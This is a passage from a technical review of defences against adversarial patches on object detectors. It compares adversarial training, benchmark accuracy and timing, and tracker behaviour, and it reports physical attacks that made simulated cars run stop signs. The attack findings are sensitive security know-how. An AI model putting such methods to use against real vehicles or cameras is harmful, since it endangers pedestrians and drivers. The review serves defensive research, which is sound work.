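On COCO, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues trained detectors only with DPatch, then tested them on DPatch and two other attacks. DETR's AP@0.5 rose from 0.352 to 0.501 on DPatch, from 0.310 to 0.435 on the patch method of Brown and colleagues, and from 0.327 to 0.435 on the third attack. Clean performance improved in five of six comparisons and fell in the other, from 0.519 to 0.501 for Faster R-CNN on one set of images. The tests used only patched images that had fooled the original detector. This favours any altered detector, because almost any change to the weights would remove some of those failures.

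The INRIA results show more clearly what happens with unfamiliar patches. The table gives AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN, averaged over the patches in each group.

| Test images | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | KDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.951 | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Three natural-looking patches used in KDAT's training | 0.568 | 0.530 | 0.917 |
| Three other natural-looking patches | 0.554 | 0.517 | 0.901 |
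| Four printable patches by Thys and colleagues | 0.529 | 0.396 | 0.782 |

KDAT performed almost as well on new patches of a familiar kind as on those used in training, and somewhat worse on a different kind. It also raised AP@0.5 from 0.568 to 0.788 for shop products with printed patches, although the test set contained only 30 attacked photographs.

All of these patches were made before the hardened detector existed. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues optimised new ones against it, the attack took an average of 351 steps to succeed on Faster R-CNN, up from 325, and 426 on DETR, up from 384. An attacker therefore needs only 8 to 11% more computation. If the same increase applied to a patch that takes 3.5 hours to make, it would add about 20 minutes. KDAT seems useful against patches already in circulation, but it seems to barely slow an attacker who has a copy of the hardened detector.

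The defence leaves the time per frame unchanged, at 43.1 ms for Faster R-CNN and 34.4 ms for DETR. On that hardware, both detectors are too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

### Incremental Patch Generation and patches outside the training set

A defender who prepares patches in advance needs many different ones. In *IPG*, the usual method took 49.4 hours and more than 23,000 images to make one patch against YOLOv5. Incremental Patch Generation instead optimises a patch on about 550 randomly drawn images for 200 epochs, saves it, then continues from the saved patch with a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or 4.5 hours each. They were somewhat weaker, with an average attack success rate of 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the usual method. Using about 250 images per sample cut the time to 2.1 hours per patch and the success rate to 57.9%.

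The training experiment used 50 patches. At 4.5 hours each, they would take about nine days to make, compared with more than three months by the usual method. Half of the training images were clean. Training barely changed AP@0.5 on clean images, from 65.8 to 65.5, and cut the success rate of the training patches from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when the researchers attacked the hardened detector with new patches, the success rate was 58.8%, so the training gave almost no protection against them.

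Even the result on familiar patches needs some caution. Under the stricter definition, the hardened detector's mAP was 46.8 on clean images and 75.5 on images with the training patches, yet patches shouldn't make objects easier to find. The detector may have learned to treat a patch as a sign that an object was there, in which case a patch on an empty wall might make it report one. Li and colleagues warn about this kind of shortcut and place their patches at random positions within each box to prevent it.

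Another way to get variety is to generate new patches from old ones without optimising the new ones. Principal component analysis describes each patch in a collection as an average pattern plus a weighted mix of a few basic patterns, so choosing new weights gives a new patch almost instantly. Bayer, Becker and Münch compared five such methods, including their use in adversarial training, and found that more sophisticated ones had no advantage over principal component analysis. Patches mixed from old patterns may still not cover the ones a new attacker finds.

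### Hardening and attacking in rounds

If new patches defeat a hardened detector, the defender can add them to the training set and retrain the detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues did this for several rounds with YOLOv10 in their 2026 experiments. Starting with the ordinary detector, they optimised a patch against the current version in each round, then trained the detector to resist it. Patches from later rounds are called higher-order patches. In training, each person had a 25% chance of carrying a patch, because a higher share could teach the detector that the patch is part of a person.

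The rounds of training did little harm to performance on clean images. In the settings where the detector trained on one new patch per round, average precision for people, over a range of IoU thresholds, stayed between 0.58 and 0.59. Scores on attacked images are best compared with the 0.52 that the detectors reached on images with plain grey squares.

In the simplest setting, the detector trained on only the latest patch. Every hardened version resisted the first patch better than the ordinary detector did, but later patches did more damage. Across all combinations of patch and detector, the mean average precision was about 0.42, which is 0.10 below the grey-square level, and the worst was about 0.36, which is 0.16 below it.

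Training on three new patches per round helped, but a detector trained on the newest patches did worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set fixed this, and detectors from later rounds then did better overall. However, Bayer and colleagues found that performance under even newer patches was only partly restored, and concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough. They also warned that other optimisation settings could produce stronger patches than theirs. It remains unknown whether successive rounds eventually reach an equilibrium or whether patches and detectors can both keep improving.

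Each round of hardening went through COCO's 118,000 training images 100 times, so five rounds process about 59 million images, counting repeats. Making three patches per round takes another 52 hours in total. An attacker who obtains the final detector needs to make only one more patch, which takes 3.5 hours.

### Clean performance and new detectors

Adversarial training lowers classifiers' accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares ordinary classifiers with ones trained to resist faint whole-image noise. On ImageNet, the hardened models classified 50 to 84% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary reference model. The loss was still substantial when both models had the same architecture. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that the adversarial training methods it reviewed for object detectors also lowered accuracy.

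The losses in the patch experiments are mostly much smaller. PBCAT lost 0.8 points on INRIA, and the YOLOv5 and YOLOv10 detectors lost a point or less. Mixing in plenty of clean images and starting from a trained detector probably help. But ordinary adversarial training lost 11 points in the KDAT tests, so a defender has to measure the loss on images from the cameras the detector will use.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes RobustDet, which is designed to avoid the compromise by changing the network. A small component classifies each image as clean or adversarial, and the detector uses different weights depending on the result. RobustDet had higher mAP than two adversarial training methods on both clean and attacked images, but it did not recover all the accuracy lost to the attack. The extra component also has to run on every frame, which reduces the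 speed advantage.

The need to retrain for each new detector may be a bigger obstacle in practice. PBCAT starts from a backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, already hardened on ImageNet. Such backbones exist for common designs like ResNet-50 but not for current YOLO models, which use their own. Li and colleagues left YOLO out because they considered training a new backbone beyond the scope of their work. As a result, nobody has yet tested PBCAT on the detectors that most need a defence with no extra computation per frame.

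KDAT is easier to move to a new detector. Only one part of its loss depends on the architecture, and leaving that part out lowered DETR's AP@0.5 under attack only from 0.457 to 0.452. A company could repeat the 30 epochs of training on 200 images for every new release of its detector, but this would mainly protect against patches made for other models. To resist patches made for its own detector, the company would need something closer to PBCAT, including a hardened backbone for each new architecture.

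## Measured accuracy and speed of the defences

Most figures so far come from the researchers who designed the defences, and each group chose its own attacks, patch sizes and hardware. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues is the best independent check available because it ran the same tests on 11 defences. Three of them restored much of the accuracy lost to the patches. But none of the nine that Zheng's group timed could process a frame within 33.3 ms, the interval between frames for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

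### What the benchmark contains

Zheng and colleagues built the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset from 1,000 photographs of people in the INRIA and COCO test sets. They made 94 versions of each photograph, each with a different patch pasted onto every person, for a total of 94,000 images. For the appearing attack, they put a patch at a random place in photographs without people.

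The benchmark covers detectors more thoroughly than attacks. Its 94 patches come from 13 attacks, but three of those are versions of T-SEA and two are versions of AdvTexture, so there are 10 published methods. Eight of the 13 attacks have a patch for each of the 11 detectors, 88 in all. The other five have only six patches between them, all for YOLOv2 or YOLOv3.

In the main tests, each patch attacks a detector whose parameters the attacker knows, but the attacker takes no account of the defence.

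The researchers changed some defences to make the comparison fair. They kept LGS's method of finding the patch but filled the area with a constant colour instead of smoothing it, because smoothing does little to patches that are already smooth. They used Ad-YOLO only to locate patches for a separate object detector. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so they rebuilt the missing parts from the paper's description, which may partly explain its poor results.

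### Accuracy and time per image

The table lists the nine empirical defences from fastest to slowest, with AP@0.5 for people averaged over the 11 detectors. The lowest figure is for the worst combination of attack and detector.

| Defence | Mean AP@0.5 under attack | Lowest AP@0.5 under attack | AP@0.5 on clean images | Approximate time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 | – |
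| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 44 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 62 ms |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 71 ms |
| Z-mask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 417 ms |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 832 ms |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.4 s |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.2 s |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 30 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform almost equally on average, and all three leave the detector at least 16 points below its clean performance. NutNet has the best worst-case result and is by far the fastest of the three, so Zheng and colleagues rank it first overall.

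That ranking depends on how often patches appear. NutNet lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.3 points, while NAPGuard barely lowers it, and NutNet leads by only 0.6 points under attack. Averaged over all frames, NAPGuard is more accurate unless more than about 85% of them contain a patch. An operator might still choose NutNet for its speed or its better worst case.

The averages also hide large differences between detectors. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, with an AP@0.5 of 65.14 under attack. NutNet lowered this to 63.66 and cut the clean result from 95.58 to 87.20, so YOLOv7 performed better without it. For Deformable DETR, NutNet raised AP@0.5 under attack from 4.56 to 66.56.

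The column of lowest results overstates how well some defences perform, because it evidently leaves out the attacks that target only one or two detectors. AdvCloak, a patch for clothing, reduced SAC's result to 4.17, compared with 20.62 in the table.

A defence can improve detection substantially even when its masks match the true patches poorly. On T-SEA patches, NutNet raised AP@0.5 by 31 points, although its masks had an overlap (IoU) of only 18% with the true patches. NAPGuard, whose masks had an overlap of 77%, raised it by 43 points.

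Jing and colleagues reported that PAD barely reduced accuracy on clean images. They measured a loss of 0.34 points on YOLOv3 and 0.02 on Faster R-CNN, and a small gain on YOLOv5s. In the benchmark, PAD lost 1.66 points on YOLOv3, 0.11 on Faster R-CNN and 5 on YOLOv7. These results suggest that the original claim was broadly right for the detectors first tested but too optimistic for others.

### Why timings of the same defence disagree

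NutNet's 71 ms looks incompatible with Lin and colleagues' claim that it adds only 8% to total inference time. If 71 ms were 8% of a detector's time, the detector would take almost 0.9 seconds per image.

Part of the difference may come from whether the detector's own time is counted. Lin and colleagues reported about 35 ms per image for YOLOv2, so an 8% overhead is roughly 3 ms. Zheng and colleagues reported 71 ms of inference time per image, which could include the detector. If it does, and the detector also takes 35 ms, NutNet accounts for the other 36 ms, which is still about 12 times as long as 3 ms.

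Hardware could explain some of the remaining gap. Lin and colleagues don't name their GPU, and the benchmark's table of times doesn't list one. But a slower GPU should slow similar defences by similar amounts. Lin and colleagues found NutNet and LGS about equally fast, with overheads of 5.5% and 8.6%, while in the benchmark LGS took nearly 12 times as long as NutNet.

LGS needs only a few calculations per pixel, so its time of 832 ms suggests that the benchmark's version ran on an ordinary processor or used slow code. Implementation may also explain why NAPGuard took 459 ms and Ad-YOLO 62 ms, although both run a detector to find patches.

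Other groups' timings of the slower defences also differ from the benchmark's. In *PatchBlock*, a paper on a defence for small computers, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) timed Jedi at 1.133 s per image. *DisPatch* reports that PAD takes more than a minute, not counting the detector.

| Defence | Zheng and colleagues | Another group's timing |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 71 ms | 2 to 3 ms, if YOLOv2 takes 35 ms (Lin and colleagues) |
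| LGS | 832 ms | 2 to 3 ms, on the same assumption (Lin and colleagues) |
| Jedi | 3.4 s | 1.1 s (Chattopadhyay and colleagues) |
| PAD | about 30 s | more than 60 s (*DisPatch*) |

Image size may account for the difference in Jedi's times. The 1.133 s seems to come from tests on 224 by 224 pixel images, because the PatchBlock time reported beside it matches those tests. A 416 by 416 image has 3.4 times as many pixels, so Jedi would take about 3.9 s if its time grows in proportion. The close match may be a coincidence, though, because the two groups probably used different hardware.

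The benchmark is good evidence that PAD and DIFFender are unsuitable for live video. They need roughly 900 and 370 times the frame budget, and no ordinary GPU upgrade would close that gap. They are also very slow for recorded video. PAD would need more than five weeks on one machine to process one hour of video at 30 frames per second (108,000 frames). The evidence against SAC, Ad-YOLO and NutNet is much weaker, because a faster GPU or better code could bring any of them within the budget. At the measured speeds, all three would already suit a traffic camera that allows 100 ms per frame, provided the detector can run in the remaining time.

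The benchmark gives no times for the two certified defences.

### What a speed report should specify

Someone who wants to know whether a defence will work on a particular camera needs more than a percentage or an average. A useful report would give:

- the processor and its power setting, the image size, and the number of images in each batch
- the steps that the clock covers, such as resizing, copying to the GPU, the defence, the detector and NMS
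- the detector's own time in milliseconds, so that readers can convert a percentage for a different detector
- latency and throughput as separate figures
- times for both clean and attacked frames, including the slowest ones

Measured speed also depends on how it is timed. A program can continue before the GPU finishes its work, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU can record a time that is far too short.

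An average processing time can hide the slow frames, which are the most likely to cause trouble. If 99 of every 100 frames take 15 ms and the other takes 515 ms, the average is 20 ms, well within the 33 ms available per frame at 30 frames per second. But every 3.3 seconds, one frame takes about half a second, and 15 more arrive in the meantime. A report should therefore give the time within which 99% of frames finish, and the maximum.

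Latency attacks can make slow frames common, and *Can't Slow me Down* warns that the delays can spread to the real-time tasks that depend on the detector. A timing test on clean images would miss this slowdown. It would also miss the slowdown in PatchCleanser, which can need many more passes under attack.

### More patches, other shapes and false people

An attacker can easily add more patches, so Zheng and colleagues tested scenes with one, two and three of them. The table gives YOLOv3's AP@0.5 for detecting people under the T-SEA attack.

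| Defence | One patch | Two patches | Three patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 |
| SAC | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 |
| LGS | 78.37 | 74.81 | 72.63 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.23 | 83.10 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | – |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | – |

The best empirical defences scored 4 to 5 points lower with three patches than with one, about the same drop as for the undefended detector. Some of the drop is probably because three patches cover more of the image. The filters scan the whole image whatever it contains, so extra patches shouldn't add much to their running time, although the benchmark includes no separate timings for this.

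Adding a second patch barely changed the accuracy of the two certified defences, but they scored about 18 points below NutNet. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because accuracy under a single attack doesn't reflect the value of their guarantee, but it does show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy in a typical case. Zheng and colleagues give no results for either certified defence with three patches.

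A patch's shape seems to matter less than the attack that produced it. In the supplement by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet scored between 82 and 83 against square, round, dog-shaped and cartoon-like patches. NAPGuard fell from 78.5 on the square patch to 74.1 on the dog-shaped one, and the researchers attribute this drop to NAPGuard's rectangular boxes and its training on rectangular patches. But AdvCloak, a rectangular patch, was the hardest for all nine defences, and even NutNet scored only 64.1 against it.

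The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but restored fewer detections when the patch was large, presumably because a large patch hides more of the person. The choice of fill made little difference, though black did slightly better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences more than others.

For appearing attacks, a low score is good because the detector reports few false people. Without a defence, the patch by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues gave an AP@0.5 of 35.43 on YOLOv2, the detector it was designed for. PAD and NutNet reduced this to zero, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1. Ad-YOLO left it at 35.13 because its patch detector had also learned to recognise people and classified the patch as a person.

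*DisPatch* reports different results on two points. In its tests, PAD did well against hiding attacks but worse against appearing attacks, and NutNet did the reverse. Differences in the attacks or the scoring could explain this. The benchmark counts only false detections of people, so it records a success for the defence even when the detector mistakes PAD's black fill for some other object.

### Unfamiliar patches and retraining

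Natural-looking patches are harder for defences to remove, but they also do less damage. In one set of tests, the detector's AP@0.5 without a defence was 73.48 against GNAP, a patch that looks like a dog, and 36.57 against T-SEA. Against GNAP, SAC added nothing and NutNet added only 7 points, but with NutNet the detector still scored higher against GNAP than against T-SEA.

To find the reason, Zheng and colleagues compared the patches using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how much sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. For patches optimised against Deformable DETR, the distance was 61 between T-SEA and the patch method of Thys and colleagues, and 119 between T-SEA and GNAP. Training a defence on noisy patches therefore gives it few examples that resemble GNAP.

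The TC-EGA patches made for YOLOv2 are an exception that supports this explanation. They don't look natural, but they lay far from T-SEA, at a distance of 163, and NAPGuard did poorly against them too, with an AP@0.5 of 47.5 compared with 72.9 against T-SEA.

More varied training patches should improve the defences if their training data are what limits them. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own dataset, and AP@0.5 rose by an average of 15.09 points in tests on seven attacks. Two of the attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, were not in the training data.

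| Defence | AdvCloak, original | AdvCloak, retrained | AdvTshirt, original | AdvTshirt, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

The average gain was 29 points on these two attacks and about 10 on the five familiar ones, mainly because the original defences had so much room to improve against the two. SAC's result on AdvCloak alone accounts for more than 3 points of the 15-point average gain across all seven attacks.

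The results for the five familiar attacks are weak evidence of how well the defences work on new patches. The researchers used 60% of the images for training and 40% for testing, which works out at exactly 600 and 400 images per patch. If they split each patch's images that way, the defences were trained and tested on the same patches in different photographs. The AdvCloak and AdvTshirt results are better evidence, though both attacks, like many of the training patches, are designed to hide people from older YOLO models.

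The amount of training data also matters. Training NAPGuard on APRICOT, which has about 1,000 images, lowered its AP@0.5 on AdvCloak from 52.21 to 43.85. A better dataset may be the easiest way to improve a fast defence like SAC.

### Printed patches and larger images

For the physical tests, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from angles up to 90° to either side. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, where AP@0.5 was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

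LGS and NAPGuard removed a printed patch, and defences that did well in digital tests mostly did well against printed patches too. The exception was PAD, which found the patches but often also misidentified people as patches and blacked them out, so several defences with lower digital scores outperformed it.

These tests are a useful check but can't settle much. The 540 frames amount to 18 per patch, little more than one for each of the 15 combinations of three distances and five light levels, before counting changes of angle. The frames are also separate pictures, so the tests don't measure whether a defence works steadily as someone walks past.

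The benchmark results may also not hold at higher resolutions, because every image in the benchmark is 416 pixels square. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution images in which people and patches take up a much smaller part of the frame. NAPGuard's AP@0.5 for locating patches was 99.46 on INRIA but 43 to 58 on the high-resolution images, where it drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch completely. PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches, and the attack succeeded more often with PAD than without it on two of the five sets of images. The attack was also new, so image size may not explain the whole drop, but a defence that scores well in the benchmark still needs testing at the resolution of the camera it will be used with.

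### Attacks designed to beat the defence

For SAC, Z-mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks that the defences' inventors had published. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attacker's loss, so that optimisation also made the patch harder for the defence to detect. For LGS, they rewarded smoothness in the patch.

Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC. LGS and NutNet were also vulnerable, and DIFFender less so. Z-mask and Jedi held up comparatively well, because a patch that avoids strong activations or high entropy is also somewhat less effective against the detector. But their scores were already low, so the small drop doesn't make them good defences.

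PAD appeared to be the most robust defence, but the attack on it was probably weaker. Attackers normally use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. The researchers had no usable gradient for PAD because its use of the Segment Anything Model interrupts the gradient calculation. They instead required the patch to resemble its surroundings in content and image quality, the two properties that PAD checks. This is a sensible substitute, but it relies on a guess about what will get past PAD rather than a measurement.

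Researchers have known about this problem for years, and Zheng and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on it by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security". An attacker without gradients can train a similar model that provides them, or estimate them by making small changes to the input and observing the output. DIFFender's randomness also makes attacks harder, but attackers can often reduce this difficulty by averaging over many runs, as they do over random angles and lighting.

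PAD's slowness also protects it, since 1,000 trials at 30 seconds per image take more than eight hours. Optimising a universal patch with about 92,000 image passes, as in the earlier YOLOv10 example, would take about a month on one machine. A well-funded attacker could spread that work over many machines and would need to do it only once. PAD's result is therefore best read as showing that the defence has not yet been broken, and it would be valuable to test it against a serious gradient-free attack.

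### PatchBlock on a laptop and on embedded computers

Robots, cars and smart cameras often run detectors on small embedded computers with little GPU time to spare. PatchBlock, the 2026 defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, avoids using the GPU at all. It cleans each image on the ordinary processor (the CPU) while the GPU runs the detector on earlier images. It works in four steps:

1. It cuts the image into blocks with a moving window. Blocks 50 pixels wide gave the best balance between speed and accuracy.
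2. It measures how closely each block is related to its neighbours.
3. It picks out the most unusual blocks with an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits a set of data in two. An unusual item ends up on its own after only a few splits.
4. It rebuilds the suspicious blocks from their strongest components and keeps 85 to 90% of the information in them.

The second step uses mutual information:

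I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here x and y are pixel values in a block and in its neighbours, p(x) and p(y) are how often each value occurs, and p(x, y) is how often they occur together. If x and y are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so the logarithm and the sum are both zero. If every pixel is equally likely to be black or white, and x and y always match, the mutual information is 1 bit. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found unusually high mutual information where a patch was present.

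Comparing each block only with its neighbours, instead of with the whole image, makes the work grow in proportion to the number of blocks, N, instead of N². On a laptop, this cut the calculation from about 250 ms to 60 ms per image. That is still almost twice the time available per frame, and it covers only one of the four steps.

The table shows PatchBlock's time per image for classification with ResNet-50 and for person detection on INRIA. The laptop was a Lambda Tensorbook with an eight-core Intel processor. The Jetson Orin and the smaller Orin Nano are Nvidia's embedded computers.

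| Computer | Classification, 224 × 224 pixels | Detection, 416 × 416 pixels | Detection time in frame budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensorbook laptop | 74 ms | 326 ms | 10 |
| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 782 ms | 23 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 1,384 ms | 42 |

The laptop could clean about three frames per second, enough for the slowest kind of pedestrian monitoring, and the Orin Nano could clean fewer than one. Both are clearly too slow for a camera at 30 frames per second, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the detection times as "within feasible limits for real-time applications".

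These times also cover only PatchBlock's work on the CPU. The paper gives no time for YOLOv4, the detector in these tests. Even if the two run in parallel, the pipeline can go no faster than the slower one. In the classification tests on the Orin Nano, ResNet-50 alone could process about 14 images per second, but PatchBlock could supply it with only three.

The researchers process images in batches of two to four to keep both processors busy. If the CPU could clean four images in the time it needs for one, which is a generous assumption, the Orin Nano would reach about three frames per second in detection and the laptop 12. Each result would still take at least as long as before.

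PatchBlock would be even slower on larger images. Enlarging the images from 224 to 416 pixels per side multiplied the number of pixels by 3.4 and PatchBlock's time by about 4. A full 1,920 by 1,080 frame has 12 times as many pixels as the 416-pixel detection images, so cleaning it would take about 4 seconds on the laptop and 17 seconds on the Orin Nano if the time grew only in proportion to the number of pixels.

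Energy is another limit on embedded hardware. PatchBlock used an estimated 15.83 joules per batch, or 4 to 8 joules per image. At 30 images per second, it would draw 120 to 240 watts, a heavy load for a small robot. Jedi used about three times as much energy per batch.

The accuracy results look better than the timings. On INRIA, the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced the score for person detection to 14.28%, and PatchBlock raised it to 92.86%. On CASIA, a collection of videos of people walking, PatchBlock raised the score from 17.07% to 100%. However, these percentages match the fractions 2/14, 13/14 and 7/41 and are identical on all three computers, so the tests may have involved only a few dozen people. The classification tests are more convincing because they used 1,000 images per setting. On the laptop, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy under Brown and colleagues' patch from 3%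 to 68.65%, compared with 79.45% on clean images.

None of the attacks in these tests takes PatchBlock into account. In an early version of their paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the attacker knows the defence strategy, but in the published version they say only that the attacker knows the model and "other details". Both versions use patches designed years before PatchBlock existed. An adaptive attacker could try to keep the mutual information between neighbouring blocks within the normal range, but nobody knows how effective the patch would then be.

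### How far a car travels in that time

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. It travels about 1 metre in the 71 ms that NutNet takes, 4.5 metres in the 326 ms that PatchBlock needs on the laptop, and 19 metres in the 1.384 seconds that PatchBlock needs on the Orin Nano. It would travel more than 400 metres during PAD's 30 seconds.

These distances assume that a result has just arrived. If the computer processes one frame at a time, it captures the next frame only after finishing the last, and the car relies on the old result until the new one is ready. Just before each update, the information is therefore twice as old as when it arrived. On the Orin Nano, it is then 2.8 seconds old, and the car has travelled 38 metres.

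If the camera first records a pedestrian with a patch when the car is 30 metres away, NutNet finishes cleaning the frame when the car is 29 metres away. PatchBlock on the Orin Nano finishes at 11 metres, and the detector still has to process the frame before the car can begin to brake.

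## Video, whole systems and large deployments

Missing a pedestrian in one frame does little harm if the detector finds them in the next. Cars and surveillance systems receive dozens of frames per second, so they can follow objects through brief misses, compare results over time, and run a slow check on only some frames. But with so many frames, a defence that is almost never wrong can still produce thousands of false alarms a day across many cameras.

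### How a tracker bridges missed detections

A tracker typically starts a track once the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, and deletes the track after R consecutive frames without a match. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of two open driving systems, Baidu Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) and Autoware (H = 3, R = 5), and of a research paper that used R = 40.

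Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from a detector in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. The chance that it hides the pedestrian in six consecutive frames is 53%, but for 40 frames it is 1.5%. If the patch works in 70% of frames, those chances fall to 12% and less than one in a million.

Real misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames show the patch from nearly the same angle and distance. This clustering helps the attacker. A patch that always works between 20 and 10 metres and never works elsewhere has a mediocre average success rate, but it causes about 21 consecutive missed frames at 30 frames per second, because a car at 50 km/h takes 0.7 seconds to cover those 10 metres. That is enough to delete the track if R is 6 but not if R is 40. However, a larger R also lets false tracks build up during a latency attack.

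### From missed stop signs to missed stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run the sign. They printed signs carrying five published attacks, each aimed at one of four detectors, and filmed them outdoors at distances from 45 down to 4 metres. For each stretch of road, they calculated how often the detector missed the sign. They then ran a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and speed control, and randomly deleted the sign's detections at those rates.

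None of the five attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although their average success rates on single frames ranged from 5 to 71%. The patches worked mainly at long range. With one of them, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. The car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, so the tracker had picked up the sign in time.

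The highest average success rate, 71.2% for the RP2 attack on YOLOv2, is also misleading. It covers nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres YOLOv2 never detected the sign even without a patch. By the same measure, a stop sign with no patch would have a success rate of 66%.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they changed the mix of sign sizes used in training. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL / D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so a car records four times as many frames with the sign 50 pixels wide as with it 100 pixels wide. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally, so too much of their training used close-ups. Second, the researchers concentrated on the distances between where the detector can first find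 the sign and where the car must start braking. Closer than that, hiding the sign makes no difference because the car can't stop in time.

With both changes, the car ran the sign in about 72% of runs, averaged over the six combinations of attack and speed in which it had reliably stopped for a clean sign. The first change alone gave 20%, and the second alone gave 28%. The attack was strongest against YOLOv5 at 35 mph, where the patch hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres and the car did not stop in any of the ten runs. At 25 mph, the redesigned patch succeeded in only one of ten runs, and only after the researchers added a smoothness penalty.

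The older attacks also don't score zero under all tracker and braking settings, and with other settings one of them caused violations in 18% of runs on average. Patches on a pedestrian's T-shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs before the redesign and 82% after it, but there is no comparison with an ordinary shirt. The simulator also deleted detections independently of each other, which makes long streaks of misses rarer than they probably are on a road. So the average on single frames is not a reliable sign of safety or danger.

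### Tests on commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs that fooled a car consistently in real driving. Later tests on more cars gave less alarming results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, making five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tried three hiding attacks on each pair, with patches made on each of two detectors, for 30 combinations.

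The researchers drove each combination three times on a rooftop car park at 5 mph and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign. Two combinations worked in all three runs, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much more convincing than any single result, because three runs are too few to rule out an attack in one combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight.

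Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

They also found that three of the four cars store a sign's type and position until they pass it. They showed the sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker would typically have dropped it within three seconds.

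This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Divide the approach into m short periods, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in period j. Then

P(hide) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

A hiding attack has to succeed in every period, while an appearing attack, which creates a false sign, needs to succeed only once. With five periods and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. The researchers, who had full knowledge of the detector, applied these formulas to printed stop signs at distances up to 30 metres.

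| Hiding attack | Average success on single frames | Estimated success against a car that stores signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The appearing version of SIB had an estimated success rate of 87.6% under the same conditions and 64.2% on detectors it was not made for. The formulas assume that the periods are independent, so they probably understate how often a well-placed hiding patch works.

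Memory can't fully explain the field results, because the only car that the patches fooled was one that stores signs, and the car without this memory resisted every attack. The low speed may also have protected the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a patch has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign each second, the sign stays hidden for the whole approach 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% of the time at 30 mph. Tests at ordinary road speeds might therefore find more successful attacks, although they would be harder to run safely.

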